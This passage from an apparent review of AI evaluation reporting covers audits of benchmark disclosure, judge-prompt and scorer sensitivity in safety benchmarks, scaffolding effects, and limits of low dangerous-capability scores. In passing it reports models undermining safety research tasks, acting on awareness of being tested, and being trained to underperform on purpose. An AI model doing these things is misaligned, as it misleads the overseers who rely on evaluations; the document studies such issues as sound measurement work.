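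Reporting rates for evaluation dates are also fairly comparable across audits, since a paper either gives a date or does not. Among medical papers, the share that gives one is 28% in the broad sample of Gringras and Salahshoor, 35.8% in radiology, 39.4% for chatbot health advice and 50.9% in top journals. The order is plausible, because stricter journals may ask for more detail. Gringras and Salahshoor's figure may also be lower because they told their model not to accept substitutes such as the submission date.

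Audits measure prompt reporting differently, so their figures are easy to misread. Korn and colleagues found prompts printed word for word in 69.58% of software engineering papers, compared with 41.1% for full prompts in radiology. The first figure seems to include papers that printed only some of their prompts. Including radiology studies with partial prompts raises the radiology figure to 74.0% and eliminates the 28-point gap. The 71.9% in the Frontier Lag audit is for reporting a prompting strategy, a weaker standard than printing the prompts, and should not be compared with these figures.

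Software engineering papers reported temperature far more often than medical papers did. But many medical researchers type their questions into a chatbot, where they usually cannot set the temperature, and only 25.2% of the radiology studies mentioned using an API. Some of the papers that don't report a temperature may therefore describe studies in which the researchers never controlled it.

Coding errors distort low rates more than high ones. Let t be the true share of papers that report a setting, m the share of those papers that the coder misses, and f the share of the other papers that the coder wrongly credits. The published rate r is then

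r = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f, which gives t = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

If both kinds of error occur 5% of the time, the published 71.9% for prompting strategy would correspond to a true rate of 74.3%, and the 18.4% for evaluation dates to 14.9%. The 5.6% for tool use would correspond to only 0.7%, so nearly all of the apparent disclosures would be mistakes. The combined figure of 1.18% is open to a different error, because a paper fails if the coder misses a single setting. With six applicable settings and a 5% chance of missing each, the coder would recognise only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the papers that reported everything. Correcting for this alone would raise 1.18% to only 1.6%.

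Human coders make mistakes too. Evertz and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.55 across the nine faults they coded, which is moderate agreement. The reviewers then discussed their differences. Korn and colleagues trained on shared papers but then mostly worked alone, with a check of five papers per person.

The effect of missing full texts on the Frontier Lag figures can be roughly estimated. About half of the papers it read in full are medical, compared with a third of all included papers, and medical papers give evaluation dates more often. Weighting medical papers by their share of all included papers would lower the figure for evaluation dates from 18.4% to about 15%. The papers without full text may differ in other ways, but their abstracts disclose evaluation dates and prompting strategies about as often as the other abstracts. Papers from 2026 are also under-represented, which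 lowers the combined figure slightly if disclosure is improving.

DeepSeek read the PDF of each paper, so it would probably have missed settings given only in a separate supplement or in released code. Some papers that failed may therefore meet this report's definition of reporting, particularly in coding, where researchers often release their software.

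## What audits of model reports and leaderboards find

Leaderboards and model reports often publish a score in one place and its settings, if at all, in another, such as a footnote, a help page or released code. No one could read all of these sources for a hundred thousand scores, so the largest audit checked the fields of a shared database instead. Its findings therefore depend on how the data got into that database.

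### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined 101,955 published results from a public database, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues sorted them into 50,461 combinations of one model, one benchmark (or part of one) and one metric, and checked whether each was reported with the settings needed to repeat the run.

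The audit required only the temperature and the token limit for ordinary tests. For tests of agents, it also required the harness, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run.

| Field | Share of combinations where it is empty |
|---|---|
| Token limit | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent's plan and run limits (agent tests only) | 100% |
| At least one required field | 96.5% (48,698) |

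This standard is lenient, because a result with both settings filled in would pass even if its prompt, few-shot examples, extraction rule and random seed were all unknown.

Reuel and colleagues also compared first-party results, which the model's developer publishes, with third-party results from anyone else. Both kinds existed for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the third-party records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in and the developers' records had 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is worse when developers test their own models.

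### Two figures for disagreement

The audit counts two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range (5 points on a 0-to-100 scale). It gives two rates of divergence between organisations, 7.2% and 51.9%, which have different denominators.

The 7.2% is a share of the model-benchmark pairs that had results from more than one party. Of 49,865 pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Scores diverged on at least one metric in about 65 of the remaining 900 or so. The 51.9% is a share of groups in which at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. Scores diverged in 94 of these 181 groups.

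The 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 pairs, so more than 700 pairs had no scores to compare, perhaps because the organisations had used different metrics. The 7.2% figure counts all of those pairs as agreement. The higher figure is a better measure of how often organisations disagree when their scores can be compared.

Even so, it probably overstates how often settings cause disagreement, because the 5-point threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test of 30 problems, such as AIME'24, a difference of two problems exceeds the threshold.

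Some of the compared scores may also belong to different models or benchmarks. The audit uses software to match the different names that sources give to the same model, metric or benchmark. In a hand check of 200 names of each kind, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors are independent, about a third of combinations of model, metric and benchmark contain at least one wrong match, though the software probably matches common names better than rare ones. It also groups dated snapshots under one product name, so gpt-4o-2024-11-20 becomes GPT-4o.

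In one of the audit's own examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while another organisation, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may well come from different models.

Different metrics can also share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues computed it for Llama-2-7B and got 5.47 with one program and 8.79 with another. Both programs start from the same total error, but one divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

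Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think differences in evaluation setup are the likely cause. This is plausible but hard to check, because 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results in the audit omit the temperature, the token limit or both.

### Whether an empty field means silence

The EvalEval Coalition is the research group behind both the audit and the database. On the audit's website, an empty field means that the source did not give the setting. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says the project treats "every absent field as a claim not made", and its guidance for researchers says a blank means "not reported". This would be right if someone had looked for the setting each time and failed to find it.

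Batzner and colleagues' account of the database suggests that settings are often missing because nobody looked for them. For three common harnesses, a converter reads the full log of a run and copies the temperature and token limit if the log has them. Volunteers wrote separate converters for public leaderboards, and each keeps only certain fields. The one for Artificial Analysis keeps scores, prices and response times, while others keep scores, costs and details of the model. The database is designed to accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. When its 31 source formats are weighted equally, the temperature and the token limit are each filled in 23% of the time.

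A worked example in the audit's appendix shows how a published setting can go missing. The record gives GPT-4o a score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, from a leaderboard run with HELM, a harness developed at Stanford University. It lists the harness version as "unknown" and omits the temperature and token limit. Those two settings are probably missing because the collectors used the leaderboard's summary file. HELM also releases logs of its runs, and the database has a converter that extracts both settings from them.

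Some blank fields are for settings that do not apply to the test. The database holds 27,444 results from a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models, which used six tests. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard scored four of them by accuracy over a fixed set of answer options. Its harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the model generates no text, and neither the temperature nor the token limit applies. Those four tests account for 18,296 of the results.

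If all 18,296 are in the audit's corpus, more than a third of its combinations failed because they did not report settings that their runs did not have. Removing them would hardly change the main figure, since 30,402 of the remaining 32,165 combinations (94.5%) would still have an empty field.

On the other two tests, IFEval and MATH, the model does write an answer. Hugging Face gives the number of examples (none for IFEval, four for MATH), the measure and the command that runs the harness. A reader would have to look for the token limit in the harness's files, and the command points to a branch that had not yet been merged. This is partial reporting under the definition used above for research papers, but the audit does not distinguish it from reporting nothing.

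The developers' 0.0% is also suspicious. Each of the 180 pairs had two fields, and filling just one field in total would have raised the average to about 0.3%, so apparently all of them were empty. Some developers do publish such settings, as Meta did when it gave a limit of 1,024 tokens for its GSM8K runs. The complete absence looks more like a problem in how developers' scores reached the database than 180 separate omissions. Developers may still disclose less than outside evaluators do, but the audit's comparison is weak evidence for it.

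The audit's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark has three of 28 fields filled in, or 10.7%. Most of the 28 fields come from summary cards that a language model writes from a benchmark's paper and repository, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card had an average of 93% of fields filled in, and the rest 11%. The median therefore mainly reflects that two thirds of the benchmarks had no card yet.

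The 96.5% is best treated as an upper limit on how often sources omit these two settings. Whatever the reason for a blank, people who rely on the database don't have the setting. Checking 200 randomly chosen blanks against the original sources would show what share are real omissions, to within about 7 percentage points.

### The revised rule

The coalition has since changed its rule, apparently to deal with some of these problems. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items:

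- decoding (temperature or a similar setting)
- output length
- reasoning budget
- harness
- harness version
- handling of long contexts
- test set
- number of attempts

Each item counts only for the runs it applies to. Reports no longer need to give a temperature or token limit for runs scored from probabilities, and they need to give the number of attempts only for agent runs.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of 134,652 combinations leave out at least one item that applies. Output length is missing most often (77%), followed by decoding (76%). The overall share was previously 96.5%, but the fall does not show that reporting has improved, because the rule and the collection of results both changed. The rate of divergence between organisations also fell, from 51.9% to 21%, so it depends heavily on which results are in the database.

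The new rule also has a flaw, because it can pass sources that don't state the reasoning budget. If nothing in a record shows whether the model used reasoning, the rule drops the budget from the list, so a source that never mentions reasoning can pass. A source that states only that reasoning was on can also pass, because the rule counts this as disclosing the budget. The website also claims that results with a missing item "cannot be independently re-run", which is too strong because the setting may be in a log that nobody imported.

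Even full logs do not guarantee that a leaderboard score can be repeated. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new responses contained text and earned a few points. On another, the official run and the rerun used different questions despite following the same procedure, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Saved prompts and responses revealed both problems, which reporting the temperature and token limit would not have done.

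### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reading reports by hand avoids most of the doubt about blank fields but limits an audit to a few documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and grades each against STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests.

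STREAM has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for a judge model, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each criterion lists minimum elements and further elements. A report received partial credit for a criterion if it contained all the minimum elements, and full credit if it also contained all or most of the further elements.

Two of the three authors graded most tests independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. Because time was short, only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. Before finalising the grades, the authors sent them to the developers and considered any objections.

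The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

The developers left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while the other two gave human scores without confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. A developer could therefore have improved its report considerably just by adopting practices its competitors already used.

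None of the reports met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. These included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in enough detail, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. The Claude report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning.

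The lack of detail on elicitation is the most serious of these gaps. Developers use such tests partly to rule out a danger, and a low score can do that only if someone tried hard to get a high one. The reports gave some basic information on elicitation, but not enough for a reader to judge whether better prompts, better tools or more reasoning time would have raised the score.

These grades involve judgement, and all three authors had helped to write STREAM. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little about these tests to compare, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. The models are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

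### Model reports in 2026

A more recent review is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula. It summarises a comparison of Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. Michael Riegler, who led the work, also co-wrote the Evaluation Cards paper.

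Simula asked whether outsiders could verify the results and found that they could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores. Some of these scores depended on Anthropic's internal test software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or configurations that the public API does not offer. Outsiders might be unable to repeat such a run even if the developer disclosed every setting. When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could run the models at all, because the company had shut them down to comply with a US export control order.

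Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who gets a lower score than Anthropic did therefore cannot easily tell whether the cause is the safeguard, the test software or the budget.

Simula found similar limits in the reports from OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic's higher for comparing its models with other companies' and for disclosing whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details of the leaks.

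Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic's report puts too reassuring a headline above a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than earlier versions to undermine safety research tasks. Counting the fields a report fills in would not reveal this problem, because Anthropic did publish the result.

Anthropic's reports from autumn 2026 show how much a reader needs to know about what was tested. They may describe this better than average, since Abraham and Bucknall credited only Anthropic, out of nine developers, with naming the exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation.

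Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, so the scores do not directly describe the version that most people use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the next pair also shares an underlying model.

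The system tested in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 varies from test to test. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The system customers use could do better, because the safeguards might stop some of the malicious requests that the model accepts.

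For another test, which measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This is a sensible way to measure what the model could do if its safety training failed. The report's summary ranks the variant above Claude Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1, but does not state whether those two were also helpful-only variants. If they were the ordinary versions, refusals could account for part of the difference.

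The report on Mythos 5.2 includes an outside assessment by the testing organisation METR (2026) of how far the model could automate AI research. METR dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November, and identifies the model as an early snapshot, which another METR publication labels "Model 3 Early". Readers can therefore see that METR may not have tested the released version, but they have no public model name to use to run the same snapshot. METR also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so its conclusion is only partly based on tests that others could repeat.

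METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well on one task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model.

A safety result from the same report shows that a well-defined score can still be hard to use. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test and acts on that knowledge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of being tested is linked to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

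The scale and the threshold are clear, but cheema finds the wording around the results confusing and the disclosure incomplete. Anthropic also says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount a good safety score for Mythos 5.2.

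## How settings change safety scores

A test of harmful responses usually has no reference answer, unlike an arithmetic test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that nobody can observe harmfulness directly, so evaluators infer it from signs such as compliance with a malicious request or the amount of usable detail. The judge does this by following a *rubric*, the part of its prompt that defines what counts as harmful. Changing the rubric therefore changes what the score measures, unlike changing an extraction rule, which affects how often the program finds the model's answer.

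Errors in safety tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is. If a faulty parser lowers a model's GSM8K score by 6 points, the model looks less capable than it is, and its developer has a reason to find the fault. On a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the same fault makes the model look less dangerous, so the developer has little reason to check the result. Tests for harmful responses have a similar bias, because a blank or truncated response rarely contains anything harmful and so usually counts as safe.

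### Twelve prompts for one judge

HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response to each request from six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response with each of 12 prompts. All 12 used the same rubric, which counts a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Half of the prompts told the judge to split the response into claims and check each one, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

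| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate, % | Highest, % | Spread, points | Largest spread from wording alone, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the spread occurs between prompts of the same design, as the last column shows. One prompt opens with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and another with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% under one and 35.1% under the other. GPT-4.1's rate hardly changed, probably because few of its responses were borderline.

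The third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four designs. Zhang suggests that descriptions of the judge such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made it stricter. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the third wording had the same effect in the prompts without a persona. The paper prints the opening instructions but only outlines the rest of each prompt, so the cause may be in the text it doesn't print.

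Most of the effect comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, which alone would move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average over the six models moved by about 12. Judges may reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Misinformation, the next most sensitive category, varied by 5.4 points. Chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, but that is large relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

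The ranking of the six models was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places, with rates of 7.9% and 5.8% under one prompt and 15.0% and 16.8% under another. The gaps between models were much less stable than their order. DeepSeek V3's rate exceeded GPT-4.1's by 10 points under one prompt and by 32 under another.

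In a supplementary experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5 marked the largest share of responses harmful, 14.2% compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it judged responses only under the third wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% on those wordings in the main experiment, so GLM-5 may be the more lenient of the two.

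No human marked the responses, so these results don't show which prompt is right. DeepSeek V3's true rate under the shared rubric could be 13%, 37% or something outside that range. Zhang concludes that safety benchmarks are under-specified, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inaccurate.

### Five benchmarks taken apart

Zhang kept the rubric and the requests fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied both, using five benchmarks whose categories of harm all derive from the usage policies of major AI providers. They split each benchmark into its set of requests and its *scorer*, which includes the judge model, the judge prompt, the rubric, the scale and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Each of 13 open models answered each request once, and all five scorers marked every response, so differences between scorers could not come from the models.

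The table shows how far apart the scorers can be on the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. It gives the share of responses that each scorer marked unsafe.

| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | No refusal, and specific, convincing content | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
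| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | A high degree of compliance against policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The 97% rate is little evidence about the models, since the ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates close to 100% on the other benchmarks' requests. Three of the scorers use the same judge model and their rates still differ by 16 points, so the judge model cannot be the only cause of the differences between scorers. The experiment does not separate the effects of the rubric, the scale and the threshold.

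Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer but kept the same set of requests, and when they changed the requests but kept the same scorer. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changing the scorer and 0.099 for changing the requests. They call this result suggestive. It is weak evidence that the scorer matters more, because the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 0.155 includes the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, whose extreme rates would inflate it.

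Without that scorer, rankings were stable at the two ends. In every combination, Gemma-2-9B stayed among the three safest models, and two models altered to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. Any of these benchmarks could therefore help a developer choose between a well-protected model and one with its safeguards removed, though a developer would hardly need a benchmark for that choice. Rankings in the middle varied more. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions, and two others, fine-tuned for medicine and finance, moved across six.

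Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately on each category and compared the rankings between benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings correlated more strongly with rankings on other harms within the same benchmark, at 0.69 on average, than with privacy rankings on other benchmarks. The same was true of political campaigning and hate. The analysis is exploratory and matches categories by their labels, so some of the disagreement may come from benchmarks that use "privacy" for different kinds of request.

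Many of the disputed responses explained something, such as how criminals use data from a breach, without giving instructions. A scorer that penalises any substantive explanation marks such a response unsafe, while one that penalises only step-by-step detail marks it safe. Some scorers penalised refusals that included an explanation.

### Judges compared with people

Human marks can show whether judges err in a particular direction. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes tested two open models from 2024 in ten languages. The judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. The judge often accepted these because of the warning.

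The institutes' next joint exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much more disagreement between judges and human markers this time. Across nine languages, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human markers failed these agents for starting the task, while some judges passed them because they had not finished it.

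In both exercises, the judges' mistakes typically made the models look safer than the human marks did, but in Mandarin both judges in the agent exercise were stricter than people. A disagreement rate overstates the effect on the score because opposite errors cancel. If a judge wrongly passes 12 responses in 100 and wrongly fails 3, it disagrees with people on 15% of them but raises the pass rate by only 9 points.

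Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Seah and colleagues describe tasks that annotators could not agree on, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw a response again. They recommend testing a judge with several models, phrasings and languages before using it, and sending borderline cases to people.

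### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Many tests of bias, truthfulness and sycophancy avoid the need for a judge by offering answer options, one of which counts as safe. A program can then score the answer as it would for any other multiple-choice question. The drawback is that people rarely talk to a model in multiple-choice form.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. The sycophancy questions describe a user with strong opinions, and an answer counts as safe if the model doesn't simply agree with the user.

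| Test | With options | Open-ended | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

All three safety scores were higher without answer options, while the MMLU score was lower. On a knowledge test, the options help a model that can recognise the right answer but not produce it. On the sycophancy test, they may lower the score by showing the model the agreeable answer, though Gringras did not test this explanation.

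The effect of answer options on sycophancy scores varied so much between models that it changed their order. With options, GPT-5.2 gave a safe answer 57.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 42.1%. Without them, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 75.0%. If a report omitted the answer format, readers would not know that the order depended on it.

The comparison changes both the answer format and the marking method, however. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open-ended ones with a separate rubric for each test. A lenient rubric for sycophancy would produce the same result as a real change in behaviour. Gringras acknowledges this but made only limited checks. Another language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended answers on BBQ and found none that the judge had wrongly marked safe, but this check did not cover sycophancy, where the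 gap is largest. The near-zero difference on facts about AI is only weak evidence that the judge was fair in general, because that test had ten questions and the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Having people mark a sample of the open-ended answers would be a stronger check.

An earlier version of the same paper shows that the scoring method alone can change results. One of its tests checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and Gringras originally detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. This method agreed poorly with the judge model that replaced it (Cohen's kappa of 0.35). The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings about agent software. Rescoring the same responses changed one result for DeepSeek V3.2 from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

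### The same model inside agent software

The main part of Gringras's study tested how safety scores change when a scaffold, software placed between the question and the model, is used. Six models answered questions from four safety tests directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which gave 60,112 usable responses. In one scaffold, the model reasoned in a loop and could use three simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could then revise it. The last, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, sent these to the model in separate calls and combined the results.

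Averaged over the tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for the loop, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Much of the drop under map-reduce seems to come from a change in the test. The calls that answered the smaller questions almost never included the answer options, so the questions were in effect open-ended. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models but none of it for Llama 4 Maverick. Restoring the options also changed the prompt in other ways, so these percentages are only a rough measure of how much the missing options mattered.

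These averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 11.0% to 29.8%, while the average over all models rose by only 0.4 points. The critic also had a small average effect, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions that come with a passage stating the answer. On questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, so a test using only those questions would have shown a slight improvement. Gringras had told the critic to look for bias, and in a related experiment, strongly worded instructions of this kind pushed models toward "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer.

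Safety scores also depend on how the evaluator counts answers the program can't read. Under map-reduce, the program could not read 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice responses, compared with 0.3% when the model answered directly. The model's safety score fell by 14.7 points if these responses counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points if the evaluator left them out.

### Averaging over several safety tests

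If a model's safety score depends so much on the test, a natural remedy is to average over several tests. Gringras estimated how well this works with a *generalizability coefficient*, G, which runs from 0 to 1. G estimates how consistently the average would rank the same models if the evaluator used other tests of the same general kind. The closer G is to 0, the more the ranking depends on the choice of tests.

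In the March 2026 version of the paper, G was 0.000, and Gringras concluded that the models' rankings reversed completely between benchmarks. In the revised version of October 2026, G is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalizability, but the revised interval is compatible with an average score anywhere from worthless to good. Four tests and six models are too few to narrow that range, so the result neither supports a single overall safety score nor shows that such a score is meaningless.

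### What a low dangerous-capability score is worth

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to get by accident, but a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the evaluator used a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, separates what a model knows from how reliably it refuses and how harmful its answers are when it responds. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk if the model refuses to share what it knows. Measuring the refusal rate alone can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable help on the rest.

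A model can also score low because someone trained it to. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) reports that light extra training on a weaker model's answers could set a model's score on a reasoning test anywhere from 24% to 90%, to within about 2 points of a chosen target. The total score did not reveal this training, but the individual answers sometimes did. A heavily weakened version chose the same answer letter in 97% of its errors, while a naturally weak model's errors were spread across all the letters.

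How much reassurance a low score offers depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a dangerous result from a model that has the ability, and q₀ the chance that it reports one from a model that does not. By Bayes' rule, a test that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

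(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If an evaluator starts with even odds and the test never gives false alarms (q₀ = 0), finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 9% with strong elicitation (say, q₁ = 0.9), but only to 41% with weak elicitation (say, q₁ = 0.3). The published result would be the same in both cases, so a reader who does not know the elicitation settings cannot tell which conclusion to draw.

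To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs to measure how often the procedure brings out the ability in a *positive control*, a model already known to have it. This estimate can still be too high. If the tested model behaves differently when its input looks like a test and the control does not, the procedure will bring out the ability less often in the tested model than in the control.

How hard an evaluator should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of the people it is worried about, using methods including fine-tuning, better prompts and extra tools. The review scored this commitment 75% and asked for specifics, such as how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning. Without these details, an outsider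 cannot judge whether the developer tried as hard as a well-funded attacker would.

The evidence on how much elicitation changes these scores is mixed. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 METR finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some agent tasks. Seah and colleagues found much smaller effects in their cybersecurity tests. The institutes ran two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and InterCode, and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, nor did removing individual tools. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly helped, although one model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Only temperature had a significant effect, and only on one of the models.

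This is good evidence that small adjustments may not matter once the basic setup is adequate. But the institutes did not fine-tune the models or build better agent software for them, so the exercise provides little evidence about strong elicitation. It also began with a generous token limit. On InterCode, one model's success rate passed 50% at about 125,000 tokens, and a limit well below that would have made the model look much less capable.

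The number of attempts mattered more. On 57% of the InterCode exercises, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model had mixed results on 49%. Counting any success in ten gives full credit for these exercises, while averaging over the attempts gives partial credit. The average is a suitable measure of reliability, but counting any success better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

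The number of attempts also affects tests that measure how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One developer could report 5% and another 40% for equally robust models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists differences in the number of attempts, the judges, and the assumptions about the attacker among the main obstacles to comparing models' safety.

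## When safety scores from different reports can be compared

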